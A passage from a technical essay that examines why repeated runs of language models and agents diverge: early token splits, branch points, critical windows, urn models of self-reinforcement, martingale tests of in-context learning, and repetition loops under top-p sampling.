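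An average over 500 tasks hides most of the variation between attempts at the same task. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run with one of the agent programs. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on 37.4% of them. If each attempt at every task had had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of tasks at least once and hardly any every time. So some tasks had almost fixed outcomes, while success on many others depended on chance.

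Bjarnason and colleagues also found the first token at which each pair of runs differed. With the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically split at token 5 at its recommended temperature of 1, and at token 56 at temperature 0. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were tokens 9 and 32. Across the study, pairs typically split within the first 1% of the run.

Splitting later didn't make the results more stable. For DeepSWE-preview with that program, the standard deviation of the benchmark score was 1.0 points at both temperatures, and for the other models it was usually higher at temperature 0. The comparison is rough, because DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at temperature 0 (20.4% instead of 31.4%). Still, if the first different token decided the outcome, delaying it by fifty tokens should have had some effect. It seems more likely that the wording diverges early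 and only some later differences decide the outcome.

In one pair of runs, an agent had to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop over its pages. Both runs used temperature 0 and began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

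Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a small difference in phrasing that cascades into opposite outcomes. They may be right, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish this, because the runs must have differed at hundreds of later tokens, any of which could have been responsible. Larger samples are needed to tell whether agents usually fail through one early mistake or a gradual deviation. For this pair, the effect of the phrasing could be tested by restarting the agent many times from each of the two phrases and comparing the success rates. If the agent succeeded about half the time from both, the phrasing wouldn't have mattered.

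### Finding the tokens that matter

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this kind of restart at every token of an answer. They studied GPT-3.5, which is now old, but the method works on any model whose token probabilities are available. They had the model write one answer, then at each position replaced the original token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and had the model complete the answer 30 times for each replacement. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion. A branch point is a token where a different choice would substantially change the distribution of later outcomes, and in this method it appears as a sudden change in the mix of final answers.

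In one case, the question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Restarts from the first 33 tokens most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model had to name the actress and could write either "Robin" or "Mia". It wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. After that, nearly every restart ended with Mia Sara, and the model invented a film role for her that fitted the question. Someone who looked only at the end of the answer would not have seen that the outcome was quite uncertain a sentence earlier.

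Some branch points were harder to explain than a name. In an arithmetic problem about energy use, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote the word "by".

The share of answers with a branch point varied widely between tasks. Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions for each of seven tasks and looked for answers where the mix of outcomes changed abruptly at least once. They found such changes in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions and 27% to 32% of answers in three other tasks. They found them in only 7% of short stories with a choice of two endings, and in no answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

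Rare branch points can still add up over a long text, as rare errors do in LeCun's formula. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that an answer reaches its end without any token diverting it, and got averages between 13% and 33%.

Those figures are doubtful. The coin-flip puzzle scored only 20%, even though none of its answers had an abrupt change. With 30 completions per token, some of the apparent shifts must also be sampling noise.

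There is a simple mathematical reason why branching has to happen somewhere. Let pₜ be the chance, after t tokens, that a sampled run will end with a particular answer. The next token may raise or lower that chance, but averaged over the possible tokens it stays the same. By the end, the chance is either 0 or 1. It follows that

E[Σₜ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = p₀(1 − p₀)

The left side is the expected total of the squared changes along the run. If an answer starts with a 40% chance, that total is 0.24. A single token could account for all of it, or the chance could change by about three percentage points at each of 240 tokens. If an answer starts with a 99% chance, the total is only 0.01, so on average the tokens change the chance very little. The formula therefore determines the average amount of branching in a run, but not whether it happens suddenly or gradually.

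### Critical windows

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) explain when two identical runs diverge suddenly. They use the term critical window for a short stretch of generation in which some feature of the final text is decided. For example, a model might write stories about either cats or dogs. If we cut off the end of one of its cat stories after the cat is first mentioned and have the model finish it again, the new version will almost certainly be about a cat too. If we cut the story before the first mention, the new version may be about a dog.

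The theory compares the openings of cat stories with dog-story openings of the same length, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. While the distance is near 0, the opening doesn't indicate the animal, and a story restarted from it can be about either one. Once the distance is near 1, the opening determines the animal. The critical window is the stretch of text between these two points, and it's narrow if the distance rises quickly. The proof needs no assumptions about the texts, so it also applies to right and wrong solutions, or to safe and unsafe replies.

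Li and colleagues had a model fill in a form with five blanks, one of which decided whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across the ship. They then cut the completed form off at different points and had the model continue from each one. The chance of getting the same answers again rose sharply exactly where the model had named each choice.

They then tested three models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks, cutting answers off at successive points and restarting 100 times from each. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On a set of mathematics problems, such windows appeared in 42.2% of answers from Llama 3.1, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen2.5.

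Answers with a critical window were also less likely to be correct, by 41 percentage points for Llama on the mathematics problems. The difficulty of the problems may explain this without the windows causing mistakes. On a hard problem, a model is likely to get the answer wrong and also to spread its probability across several answers. The formula above implies that the wider this spread is, the more it must narrow as the model generates its response.

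### Most differences are paraphrases

In these studies, the texts split almost at once, but the result changes much less often. Khan and Kumar R compared 192 pairs of replies to multiple-choice science questions in which the wording differed and both replies stated an answer. The answers differed in two pairs. Du and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 164 programming problems and found that it wrote identical text in both number formats only 26.2% of the time, but the code passed or failed alike 97.6% of the time. Of the roughly 120 programs that differed, four had a different result. In the simulated committee discussions, too, the text changed far more often than the decision.

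The proportion depends heavily on how sure the model is. The same 3-billion-parameter model solved only about 28% of a set of arithmetic problems, and changing the format switched 19% of its answers between right and wrong. Nine answers were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its overall accuracy barely changed. A Llama model that solved 66% of the problems switched on only 2%. TinyLlama, which solved almost none, usually gave a different final number whenever its text differed at all.

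Comparing final answers is also a narrow way to test whether a difference matters. The two imagined reviewers who wrote "this scene fails" and "this scene could work harder" agree that the scene has a problem, so a program comparing their verdicts might well score them as the same. But according to the argument, differences of tone are exactly the kind that grow. A paraphrase that is harmless in a 128-token reply might matter after another 50,000 tokens, and experiments on short answers can't rule that out.

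### Would this be chaos?

People often describe this sensitivity as chaos. Mathematicians test for chaos in the strict sense with a number called the Lyapunov exponent. Start two copies of a system a tiny distance d₀ apart, and let dₜ be the distance between them after t steps. The exponent λ is the average rate at which they separate:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(dₜ / d₀)

In the limit, d₀ goes to zero and t goes to infinity. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. With λ = 0.1 per token, a difference of one millionth would take about 138 tokens to grow to one. If the exponent is negative, differences shrink, as Horváth assumes.

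This definition is hard to apply to text because two texts can't differ by less than one token. In the Feynman test, the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and then differed by a whole token, so there was no small difference whose growth could be timed.

The numbers inside the network can differ by small amounts, so it makes more sense to look for exponential growth there. Du and colleagues tracked the difference between the two formats through TinyLlama's 22 layers as it produced its first token. The difference grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 to 0.93, and stayed below 1.3% of the size of the numbers themselves. None of the 100 first tokens changed. This counts against the idea that chaotic dynamics inside the network amplify rounding noise, at least in this small model over a single pass.

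The small difference becomes a large one if it changes which token the model chooses. If both runs choose the same token, the difference is hidden but not completely removed, because servers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. Two runs with identical text can therefore still have slightly different stored numbers. Khan and Kumar R found that these stored differences changed the model's choice of token about as often as fresh rounding errors did.

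Once the texts differ, any exponent for how fast they separate depends on how one measures the distance between them. The share of tokens that differ soon nears its maximum, even if the two texts mean the same thing. Measures of behaviour, such as a bluntness score from 0 to 10, also have a maximum, so exponential growth could only be brief. Two runs sampled with independent random draws will separate even if nothing amplifies their differences, so a fair test would have to use the same random numbers for both. And since the context keeps growing, the rate of separation may have no stable long-run average.

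None of the experiments described here estimates a Lyapunov exponent for generation. The 2026 studies by Du, Khan and Bjarnason and their colleagues record where texts first differ and sometimes whether the results differ, but not how quickly the gap grows after the first difference. The argument about long runs holds even without chaos, because runs could drift apart slowly and still end up behaving very differently.

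A more practical test would be to change one token, continue many runs from each version, and compare how the two groups behave 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens later. The small difference would be growing if the groups became less alike, and something would be counteracting it if they became more alike. Bigelow and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, but only for the final answers of short texts.

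## The mathematics of self-reinforcement

The first three premises can all be true of a model whose runs don't keep growing apart. Whether the runs keep growing apart depends on how much each reply changes the chances for the next one, and on whether that effect fades as the history gets longer. Simple models from probability theory show how strong this feedback has to be.

### Errors without feedback

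Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, whatever has happened before. The formula LeCun uses puts its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Another 37% of runs contain exactly one error, 18% contain two and 8% contain more.

These runs came to differ by chance, but the formula includes no self-reinforcement. Every run still has a 1% chance of an error at the next step, so the between-run part of the variance is zero. The runs' overall error rates also become more alike with length, as their standard deviation falls from about one percentage point after 100 steps to about a tenth of a point after 10,000.

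Real errors probably aren't independent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) use independent failures as a baseline for long agent tasks, but remark that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". The agent may make more errors because its context contains its own earlier ones, which is called self-conditioning, or because the task is hard. A model of self-conditioning has to let earlier errors change the probability of later ones.

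### The Pólya urn

The simplest such model is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya introduced partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely.

Let a red ball stand for a blunt reply and a black ball for any other reply. If the urn starts with one red ball and nine black ones, the first reply has a 10% chance of being blunt. After n replies, k of them blunt, the chance that the next one is blunt is

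(1 + k) / (10 + n)

The average rate across runs stays at 10% at every step. After the first reply, for example, a tenth of the runs have a rate of 2/11 (18.2%) and the rest have a rate of 1/11 (9.1%), which averages to 10%.

The share of red balls, however, settles at a different level in each run. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share always converges to a random limit, which follows a Beta distribution. If the urn starts with one red and nine black balls, the chance that the share settles above x is (1 − x)⁹. About 4% of runs therefore settle above 30% red, and about 17% settle below 2%.

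If replies were independent, the share of blunt ones over 100 replies would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs, and this would shrink towards zero as runs got longer. In the urn model, the standard deviation levels off at 9 points.

The size of this spread depends on how many balls the urn starts with. Ten red and 90 black balls also give a 10% chance of a blunt first reply, but the long-run rates then have a standard deviation of only 3 points. With starting weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 21 points. A tester who sent the same prompt a million times and recorded only the first reply would measure a rate of about 10% in all three cases. To tell them apart, the tester would have to measure how much one blunt reply raises the chance of another.

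The urn also changes how errors are distributed across runs. If it starts with one "error" ball and 99 "correct" ones, the average is still one error per 100 steps, but about 50% of 100-step runs have no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The runs that do go wrong contain more errors on average. So if self-conditioning leaves a model's average error rate unchanged, it makes perfect runs more common, whereas people usually expect compounding errors to make them rarer.

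### Why early replies count most

One blunt reply at the start raises the expected rate from 10% to 18%. If a run still has a rate of 10% after 90 replies, its urn holds 10 red balls and 90 black, and a blunt reply then raises the rate only to 11/101, or 10.9%. Each reply adds one ball, so its effect shrinks as the number of balls in the urn grows.

For the same reason, the runs do most of their separating early. After n replies, the variance of the rate between runs is

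0.0082 × n / (n + 10)

Half of the eventual variance between runs has appeared by the tenth reply and 90% by the ninetieth. Nothing in this model pulls runs back together, yet they almost stop moving apart after a few hundred replies. The absence of a restoring force is therefore not enough to support the argument that runs of 100,000 replies will differ from each other much more than runs of 1,000.

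In recorded runs, a correlation between one reply and later behaviour can't show which replies caused the behaviour. Pemantle points out that the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many there are of each colour, not on their order. If we pick a run at random and learn only that its ninety-first reply was blunt, our estimate of its long-run rate of blunt replies should therefore rise to 18%, exactly as if we had learned only that the first reply was blunt. The late reply hardly changed the run, but it is good evidence that the run was already a blunt one. To find out what effect a reply has, we can edit it and let the run continue. In the urn, editing the first reply has about nine times the effect of editing the ninety-first.

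### Predicting a writer

In the urn, the expected future rate always equals the present rate. A run that has reached 18% may go up or down, but its average over all possible continuations is 18%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If θₙ is the rate after n replies, the property is

E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n replies] = θₙ

for every k.

The formula for branch points uses a similar fact about the chance of a particular final answer, and that fact holds for any model. The martingale property for a trait's rate is an assumption that a model can violate, because it could get steadily blunter as it writes.

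A good predictor should have this property in some situations. Suppose a reader knows that a writer is blunt in a fixed proportion of replies but doesn't know the proportion. If the reader's initial uncertainty follows the same Beta distribution as the urn's long-run rates, then after k blunt replies out of n, Bayes' rule gives the urn's formula, a probability of (1 + k)/(10 + n) that the next reply will be blunt. Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that researchers use this predictor in controlled studies of prompting.

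This gives a reason to expect self-reinforcement even in a model with no flaws. Training teaches a language model to predict text by many writers, each fairly consistent. A perfect predictor of such text would infer the kind of writer from the first few replies. When it generates text from its own predictions, its first few replies are random, but it would still treat them as evidence about the writer. It would then behave like an urn, and different runs would end up imitating different kinds of writer.

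### Testing language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models have the martingale property. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to make up the other 50. The invented patients contain no new information, so under the martingale property they shouldn't change, on average, the model's prediction for the next real patient. If they do, the model has created knowledge without new data, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

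In the main test, Falck and colleagues gave the model the results of 20, 50 or 100 coin flips and stated that the flips were independent, with a fixed but unknown probability. The model then generated more flips one at a time, each of which was added to its context. They repeated this 200 times. If the martingale property holds, the first and second halves of the generated flips should have the same average. They compared the difference between the two averages with the range that a true Bayesian predictor would give.

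Most of the models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and the larger version of GPT-3, passed when they read 50 flips and generated 25. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 flips instead. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B read 100 flips and generated 1,000, the share of 1s kept rising. Models also failed some shorter tests with other kinds of data, such as numbers from a bell curve and made-up medical records. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested that had been trained to follow instructions, generally did worst.

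These failures are evidence of shared drift. The Pólya urn would pass the test even as its runs spread out, because its average never changes. Falck and colleagues also discarded sequences with unusual averages, since a model that occasionally went off task would otherwise fail trivially. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes some of the runs that had moved furthest from the others.

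They also measured spread by giving a model the results of fair coin flips, letting it continue many times and recording how much the share of 1s varied between continuations. A Bayesian predictor's continuations vary less as the prompt gets longer, just as an urn's runs vary less when it starts with more balls. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came fairly close to this pattern, while the variation shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. So at least two models' runs spread out roughly as an urn's would, but the prompt had told them to imitate a coin of unknown bias, and a trait such as bluntness may not behave the same way.

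Later tests used more ordinary tasks. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers still in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. This drift could lower accuracy substantially. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues averaged its repeated answers. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%. The instruction to keep answering may have caused part of the fall, since it also changed the format of the task.

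The stable average doesn't show that the runs agreed, since one might have settled on answer A and another on answer B.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied chains of reasoning from six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line that predicts the next change in belief from the present belief. It should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner, whose changes of mind are unpredictable. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones.

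The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper reviews and 0.10 for contested opinions. If a score of 0.10 applied to two runs on the same question, the gap between their beliefs would grow by 10% at each step and double in about seven steps, until the beliefs neared the ends of the scale. Random errors in the scoring can't explain the positive results, because they would push the slope below zero.

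But He and colleagues compared beliefs across different questions, so their result doesn't establish that runs on the same question diverge. A model might begin every answer with a hedge and then settle on the side it had favoured all along. That would produce a positive score even if all the runs on each question ended with the same belief. The pattern also depends on the set-up. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, though none differed clearly from zero.

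*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that these test failures rule out an exact match between a model and a Bayesian predictor, but argues that their predictions can still stay close along a whole sequence. An urn may then be a fair first approximation, provided that the small errors aren't all in the same direction, though in the long coin-flip test they were.

### Response curves

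The urn assumes one particular strength of feedback. In a more general version, x is the share of balls that are red and f(x) is the chance that the next reply is blunt. Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth studied urns of this kind in 1980. When the urn holds n balls, Franchini gives the expected change in the share as

(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

The share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and to fall where f(x) is less than x. It can settle only where the two are equal. Because of the division by n + 1, changes in either direction get smaller as the run gets longer.

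If the curve is flat, with f(x) = 0.1 for every share x, earlier replies have no effect and the chance of a blunt reply is always 10%. If f(x) = x, the process is a Pólya urn, and a run has no tendency to leave whatever rate it has reached. Many cases lie between these two. If f(x) = 0.05 + 0.5x, for instance, a blunt reply makes another more likely, but only half as much as in the urn.

The table gives the standard deviation of the rate across runs, in percentage points, for four curves. Every run starts with one red ball and nine black ones, and the average rate is always 10%.

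| Replies so far | f(x) = 0.1 | f(x) = 0.05 + 0.5x | f(x) = 0.01 + 0.9x | f(x) = x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

The two middle columns satisfy the first three premises. Their runs differ by chance, the differences stay in the history, and each blunt reply makes further blunt replies more likely. But their spread grows only for a while and then shrinks, because at any share other than 10% the curve pushes the run back toward 10%. An experimenter who watched only the first ten replies would see the runs separating in both columns and might wrongly expect this to continue.

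How long the return takes depends on the slope of the curve. For a straight line with slope b, a deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/n¹⁻ᵇ. For a deviation to halve, a run has to become four times as long if the slope is 0.5, and about a thousand times as long if it is 0.9. Runs that are guaranteed in theory to converge may therefore still differ for as long as anyone uses them.

Pemantle gives a more extreme example, Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds, say, 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The share of red balls always converges to exactly one half. By the same arithmetic, however, halving a deviation from one half takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as the urn has already had, so in practice it would look just like a Pólya urn.

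Horváth assumes that the gap between runs shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. This is a far stronger pull than in any of these curves, where the pull weakens with every reply.

### Lock-in

Differences grow much larger when the curve is steeper than the line f(x) = x. Consider

f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

If half of the replies so far were blunt, the next has a 50% chance of being blunt. If 60% were blunt, the chance is 69%, and if 90% were, it is nearly 99%. A share of 40% gives a chance of 31%, and 10% gives about 1%. The more common style's chance of appearing next is higher than its share of the replies so far, so its lead tends to grow.

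If runs start with one ball of each colour, all three curves below give an average rate of 50%, but the long-run results are very different.

| Curve | Where runs settle |
|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.5 | All at 50% |
| f(x) = x | Anywhere from 0% to 100%, all rates being equally likely |
| f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²) | Half at 0% and half at 100% |

The last row shows lock-in. The curve is steep in the middle, which drives runs away from 50%, and flat at both ends, which keeps them near whichever end they reach. A run that has been blunt 99% of the time has about a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a gentle reply next.

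In general, runs near a point where the curve crosses the line f(x) = x return to that point if the curve's slope there is below 1 and move away if it is above 1. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes the same change in urn models that weight each colour by its number of balls raised to a power α. The colours even out when α is below 1, and one colour takes over when α is above 1. The curve's slope at the halfway point equals α, so the squared version has a slope of 2 there.

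Lock-in can be partial. Franchini describes customers choosing between two products. Each looks up three earlier purchases at random, then buys the majority choice with probability p and the other product otherwise. If p is below 5/6, the market ends up evenly split. At p = 0.9, one product settles at about 85% and the other at 15%, and early chance decides which one leads. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore separates runs that would all have ended alike into two groups with very different outcomes.

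A model whose slope is 0.5 and one whose slope is 2 would both become blunter after a blunt reply. To tell them apart, we have to measure how much blunter they become at several shares of blunt replies. The best-known case of feedback, in which repeating a phrase makes another repeat more likely, may also have a very different curve from tone or strategy.

### Carson's threshold

Carson proposes a related model for harmful or biased reasoning. In it, a severity x between 0 and 1 changes continuously as the model reasons:

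dx = μ(x) dt + σ(x) dW,  μ(x) = αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ

The dW term is random noise, and σ(x) sets its size. The drift μ(x) gives the average direction of movement. Its first part represents self-reinforcement, its second part represents the effect of safety training, and γ represents a small tendency for bias to appear unprompted.

Carson argues that a model corrects itself if β is larger than α. If α is larger, severity keeps growing once it passes (α − β)/(α + β). A tiny change in training could therefore turn a safe model into one whose reasoning escalates.

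The equation doesn't support this. With γ = 0, the drift is x(α − (α + β)x), which is positive below x = α/(α + β) and negative above it. With α = 3 and β = 1, the supposed threshold is 0.5, but the drift pushes severity up from any level between 0 and 0.75 and down from any level above 0.75, so 0.5 isn't a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 3, severity moves towards 0.25 and doesn't return to zero. As α overtakes β, the resting level rises smoothly past 0.5, and a positive γ only shifts it slightly upwards.

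A tipping point needs two stable levels with an unstable one between them, as in the squared response curve. The drift term in Carson's equation has only one stable level. It pulls every run towards that level, while noise keeps the runs scattered around it. The equation therefore describes, at most, shared drift with a restoring force.

Carson also has no measurements from a language model, and the paths in the paper are simulations of the equation with chosen settings. The main empirical support is earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, which Carson cites for the finding that asking models to reason step by step made harmful or biased output more likely. This is a change in the average, so it doesn't show whether some runs escalate while others recover. Carson suggests estimating the drift and noise from real transcripts, which would be a useful test of any mathematical model of this kind.

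### What the urns leave out

In an urn model, only the number of replies of each kind affects the next one, so ten blunt replies followed by ten gentle ones have the same effect as the reverse. A language model's output can also depend on the order of its context. Falck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rearranging the examples in a prompt reduced a model's performance from excellent to random guessing.

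The mathematics changes if recent text has more influence than old text. Suppose each reply copies one of the previous 20, chosen at random. Eventually 20 replies in a row will be alike, and every later reply will be the same. Limited memory therefore produces complete lock-in instead of the mild spread of a Pólya urn. But if there is always a small chance of an independent reply, the run will eventually leave this state, and its early history will stop mattering. Carson's equation makes the strongest assumption of limited memory, that only the present severity affects what comes next.

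Balls of one colour are also interchangeable, but replies with the same label can affect later replies differently. One cruel remark could influence a run more than ten curt ones, and an apology for bluntness might make the model gentler, even though it puts more text about bluntness into the context. Traits can also change together. A model that starts to write like a harsh critic may become more confident and less willing to revise its verdicts, so measuring one trait at a time could miss most of the change.

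Finally, the urn model leaves out outside input, such as user messages, files and test results. Suppose that half of the replies in a conversation come from someone else, who is blunt 10% of the time whatever the model does. If the model matches the overall share of blunt replies in its context, its response curve becomes 0.05 + 0.5x, and runs that would have stayed different slowly converge. If the other person copies the model's tone instead, the curve goes back to f(x) = x and the differences remain.

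## Evidence that models follow their own earlier output

Experimenters can measure parts of a model's response curve by writing a history themselves and recording what the model does next. Their most precise measurements are of a very narrow behaviour, repeating a sentence word for word.

### Repeating a sentence

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) coined the term "self-reinforcement effect" in *Learning to Break the Loop*, which tries to explain why models get stuck repeating themselves. They gave a 750-million-parameter model a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after a single "I love". They did this for 3,000 sentences, split equally between sentences from Wikipedia, sentences from books and sequences of random tokens.

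One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The average probability rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which is why it so often ends in a loop. In the human-written Wikipedia text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

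The effect also occurs in larger, newer models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found it in every model tested from two families, with up to 65 billion parameters. Repeating "Answer is A" to a 7-billion-parameter model raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. When two tokens kept appearing together among random words, the first made the second more likely, and this link was stronger in larger models.

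Yan and colleagues also found a likely reason. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A model that learns to predict such text should learn this pattern too, and a larger model should learn it better. The same tendency helps a model follow the examples in a prompt, such as by answering a multiple-choice question with only a letter, so developers wouldn't want to remove it altogether.

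Further training can reduce self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repetitive text, with a penalty that taught it to make each new copy of a sentence less likely than the last. The model then repeated itself much less and wrote better text. Because the strength of self-reinforcement depends on training, a curve that measures it in one model may be quite wrong for another.

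### Heads that copy

The usual explanation for this copying involves attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of these heads. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, uses these records to find what followed the current token earlier in the text, and makes that token more likely to come next. If the text contains "South Crater" and the model has just written "South" again, the induction head raises the score of "Crater".

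The paper argues that the same heads also account for much of a model's ability to pick up looser patterns from its context. If so, copying a phrase and continuing a style may use some of the same mechanisms. But continuing a harsh review takes more than the exact matching needed to copy a phrase, because the model must treat different sentences as similar.

Other heads slightly counteract copying. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, an early model. When the network already confidently predicts a token that appears earlier in the context, these heads lower that token's score.

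Copying heads also can't be the whole mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave small models the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, the models fell into repetition 82% of the time. Mahaut and Franzon then produced the same loops deliberately by showing the models the repeated passage twice. Although the output was identical, the two kinds of loop relied partly on different heads. In the deliberate loops, some heads counteracted the repetition, more strongly with each cycle. In the spontaneous loops, nearly all the heads promoted repetition slightly, and none counteracted it much.

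Most experiments on self-reinforcement give the model a prepared history and measure its response, but a model may respond differently to one it has drifted into by itself.

### Loops with no exit

Self-reinforcement makes a loop likely to continue, but a likely event repeated often enough will eventually fail to happen. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can still escape. Suppose a passage has already appeared k times, and let Qⱼ be the probability of completing another copy when there are j copies in the context. The chance that the loop lasts for at least m more copies is

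Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

Each Q is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the passage. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a 99% chance, Q is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The loop will then last for nine or ten more copies on average, with about a one-in-23,000 chance of lasting for 100.

In pure sampling, the program draws from the whole vocabulary and every token keeps some probability, so the model can leave a repetition loop at any step. It might still never leave if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough with each repetition.

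Most products use a sampling method such as top-p, which is intended to prevent odd word choices. It adds tokens to a pool, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold p, and then draws only from that pool. With a threshold of 0.9, a token whose probability is 90% or more becomes the only candidate. In the example above, every token in the sentence is over the threshold, so the chance of leaving the loop drops from nearly zero under pure sampling to exactly zero.

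Chen and Wang measured how often this happens in eleven models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by repeating English and Chinese sentences, dialogue and code up to 200 times. Under pure sampling, no passages locked. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, and the figure was at least 95% in nine of the eleven models. Half of the sentences had locked after between 5 and 71 copies.

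These percentages describe loops that the experimenters had started. When Qwen3-4B generated text freely at its recommended settings, it looped in 21% of replies to prompts that asked for tables, lists or computer-readable records, and in no replies to prompts that asked for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 16% and 7%.

Locked loops and merely long ones differ less in practice than in theory. No loop can lock at a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, yet 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured replies were still looping when they reached the 3,000-token limit. With truncation, 59 were still looping. At a temperature of 1, 24 were.

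Software can counter loops by lowering the scores of repeated tokens. Chen and Wang proved that a penalty with a fixed maximum may fail to break a loop, while one that keeps growing faster than the looping tokens' score advantage will always break it. A popular penalty called DRY has a hidden maximum for text with many line breaks, colons or quotation marks. With DRY, 150 of 1,800 structured replies from five models looped until they reached the length limit. None did after Chen and Wang added a term that grows with the number of repeats. This illustrates the fourth premise, since both versions provide a restoring force but only the one with the added term is strong enough.

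### An answer that changes the next answer

Few people worry that an agent will repeat one sentence forever. The argument about long runs holds only if the same kind of feedback also reinforces a model's judgements and habits, even when the wording changes each time.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how changing one word of a model's earlier output affects its next answer. Armstrong asked 22 models two yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. Every other token was identical, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that one word. The experiment covered 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups.

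The first answer shifted the odds of the second in every model. Armstrong also found that, whatever the subject, answering "Yes" instead of "No" changed each network's internal state in a similar direction. Erasing that direction removed at least 83% of the effect on the second answer, while erasing a random direction left most of it. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least over one step, because a single token in the context changed a judgement about something else.

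Armstrong's experiment is weaker evidence for the third premise, because the shift doesn't always go the same way. Armstrong pushed the internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" and recorded the effect on the second question. In three models trained to follow instructions, the push made "Yes" less likely for between 14% and 49% of questions, compared with at most 21% in the versions without that training. In a fourth model, the push made "Yes" less likely for 96% of questions, and changing only the opening instructions could reverse the direction of the attention heads' response.

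Some reversals are reasonable. For example, someone who has said that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain a reversal that depends on the wording of the instructions. An early answer can therefore strongly affect later answers without making similar answers more likely.

### Errors that lead to more errors

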